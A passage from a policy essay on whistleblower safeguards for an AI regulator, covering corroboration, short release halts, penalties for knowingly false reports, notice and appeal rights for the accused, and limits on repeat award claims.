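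Congress could avoid this problem by giving the final decision to an independent judge and sending any money left after awards to the Treasury. BIS would lose a source of income, so Congress would have to pay for the bureau's investigators through regular appropriations. The informant's percentage could stay the same, since she doesn't decide whether the company is guilty.

### What the safeguards cost

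Requiring corroboration, meaning independent evidence that supports a report, protects the accused against both lies and mistakes. Logs, payment records and measurements should count as corroboration, because if the law demanded a second witness, a company could escape punishment whenever only one person knew what it had done. Checking such evidence takes time, which is a serious drawback if a dangerous model is about to be released. The regulator could be allowed to halt a release for 14 days on weaker evidence, with a quick hearing before a judge. If the model would have earned $5 million a day, a mistaken halt would cost the company $70 million, so even this limited power should require some evidence beyond an anonymous tip.

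Penalties for false reports should apply only to people who knew their report was false. Proving this usually requires a second case, in which the court can also make mistakes. Buccirossi and colleagues point out that companies have the money and the motive to pursue such cases harshly, partly as a warning to other employees. A public prosecutor should therefore decide whether to charge an informant with lying. Some liars would go free, but if companies could easily sue every informant whose report failed, honest informants would be frightened too.

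Notice and a right to reply could resolve many honest mistakes quickly. The head of testing might need only ten minutes to explain the storage fault. But if he had deleted the results, early notice would let him delete the backups too. The regulator should secure the records first, then tell him the accusation and give him time to answer before naming him publicly or imposing a penalty. It can withhold the informant's name at this stage. A right of appeal protects him from the regulator's own errors, although it also delays the informant's award.

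People accused of security violations need these rights too, since they can lose their careers without a trial. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer at a defence contractor, lost his security clearance and then his job in the 1950s over statements from people he was never allowed to question. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the President had clearly authorised revoking clearances in this way.

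Limits on repeated claims protect companies from answering the same accusation many times. The False Claims Act bars copycat lawsuits once someone has filed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* explains, but a poorly prepared first lawsuit can then block a better one. The SEC can permanently bar people who keep filing frivolous award claims. This saves staff time, but it is harder to enforce against anonymous informants unless their lawyers must identify them in confidence. An AI regulator should bar such filers from awards but still read their tips, because someone who has made three baseless claims could be the only person who sees a falsified log.
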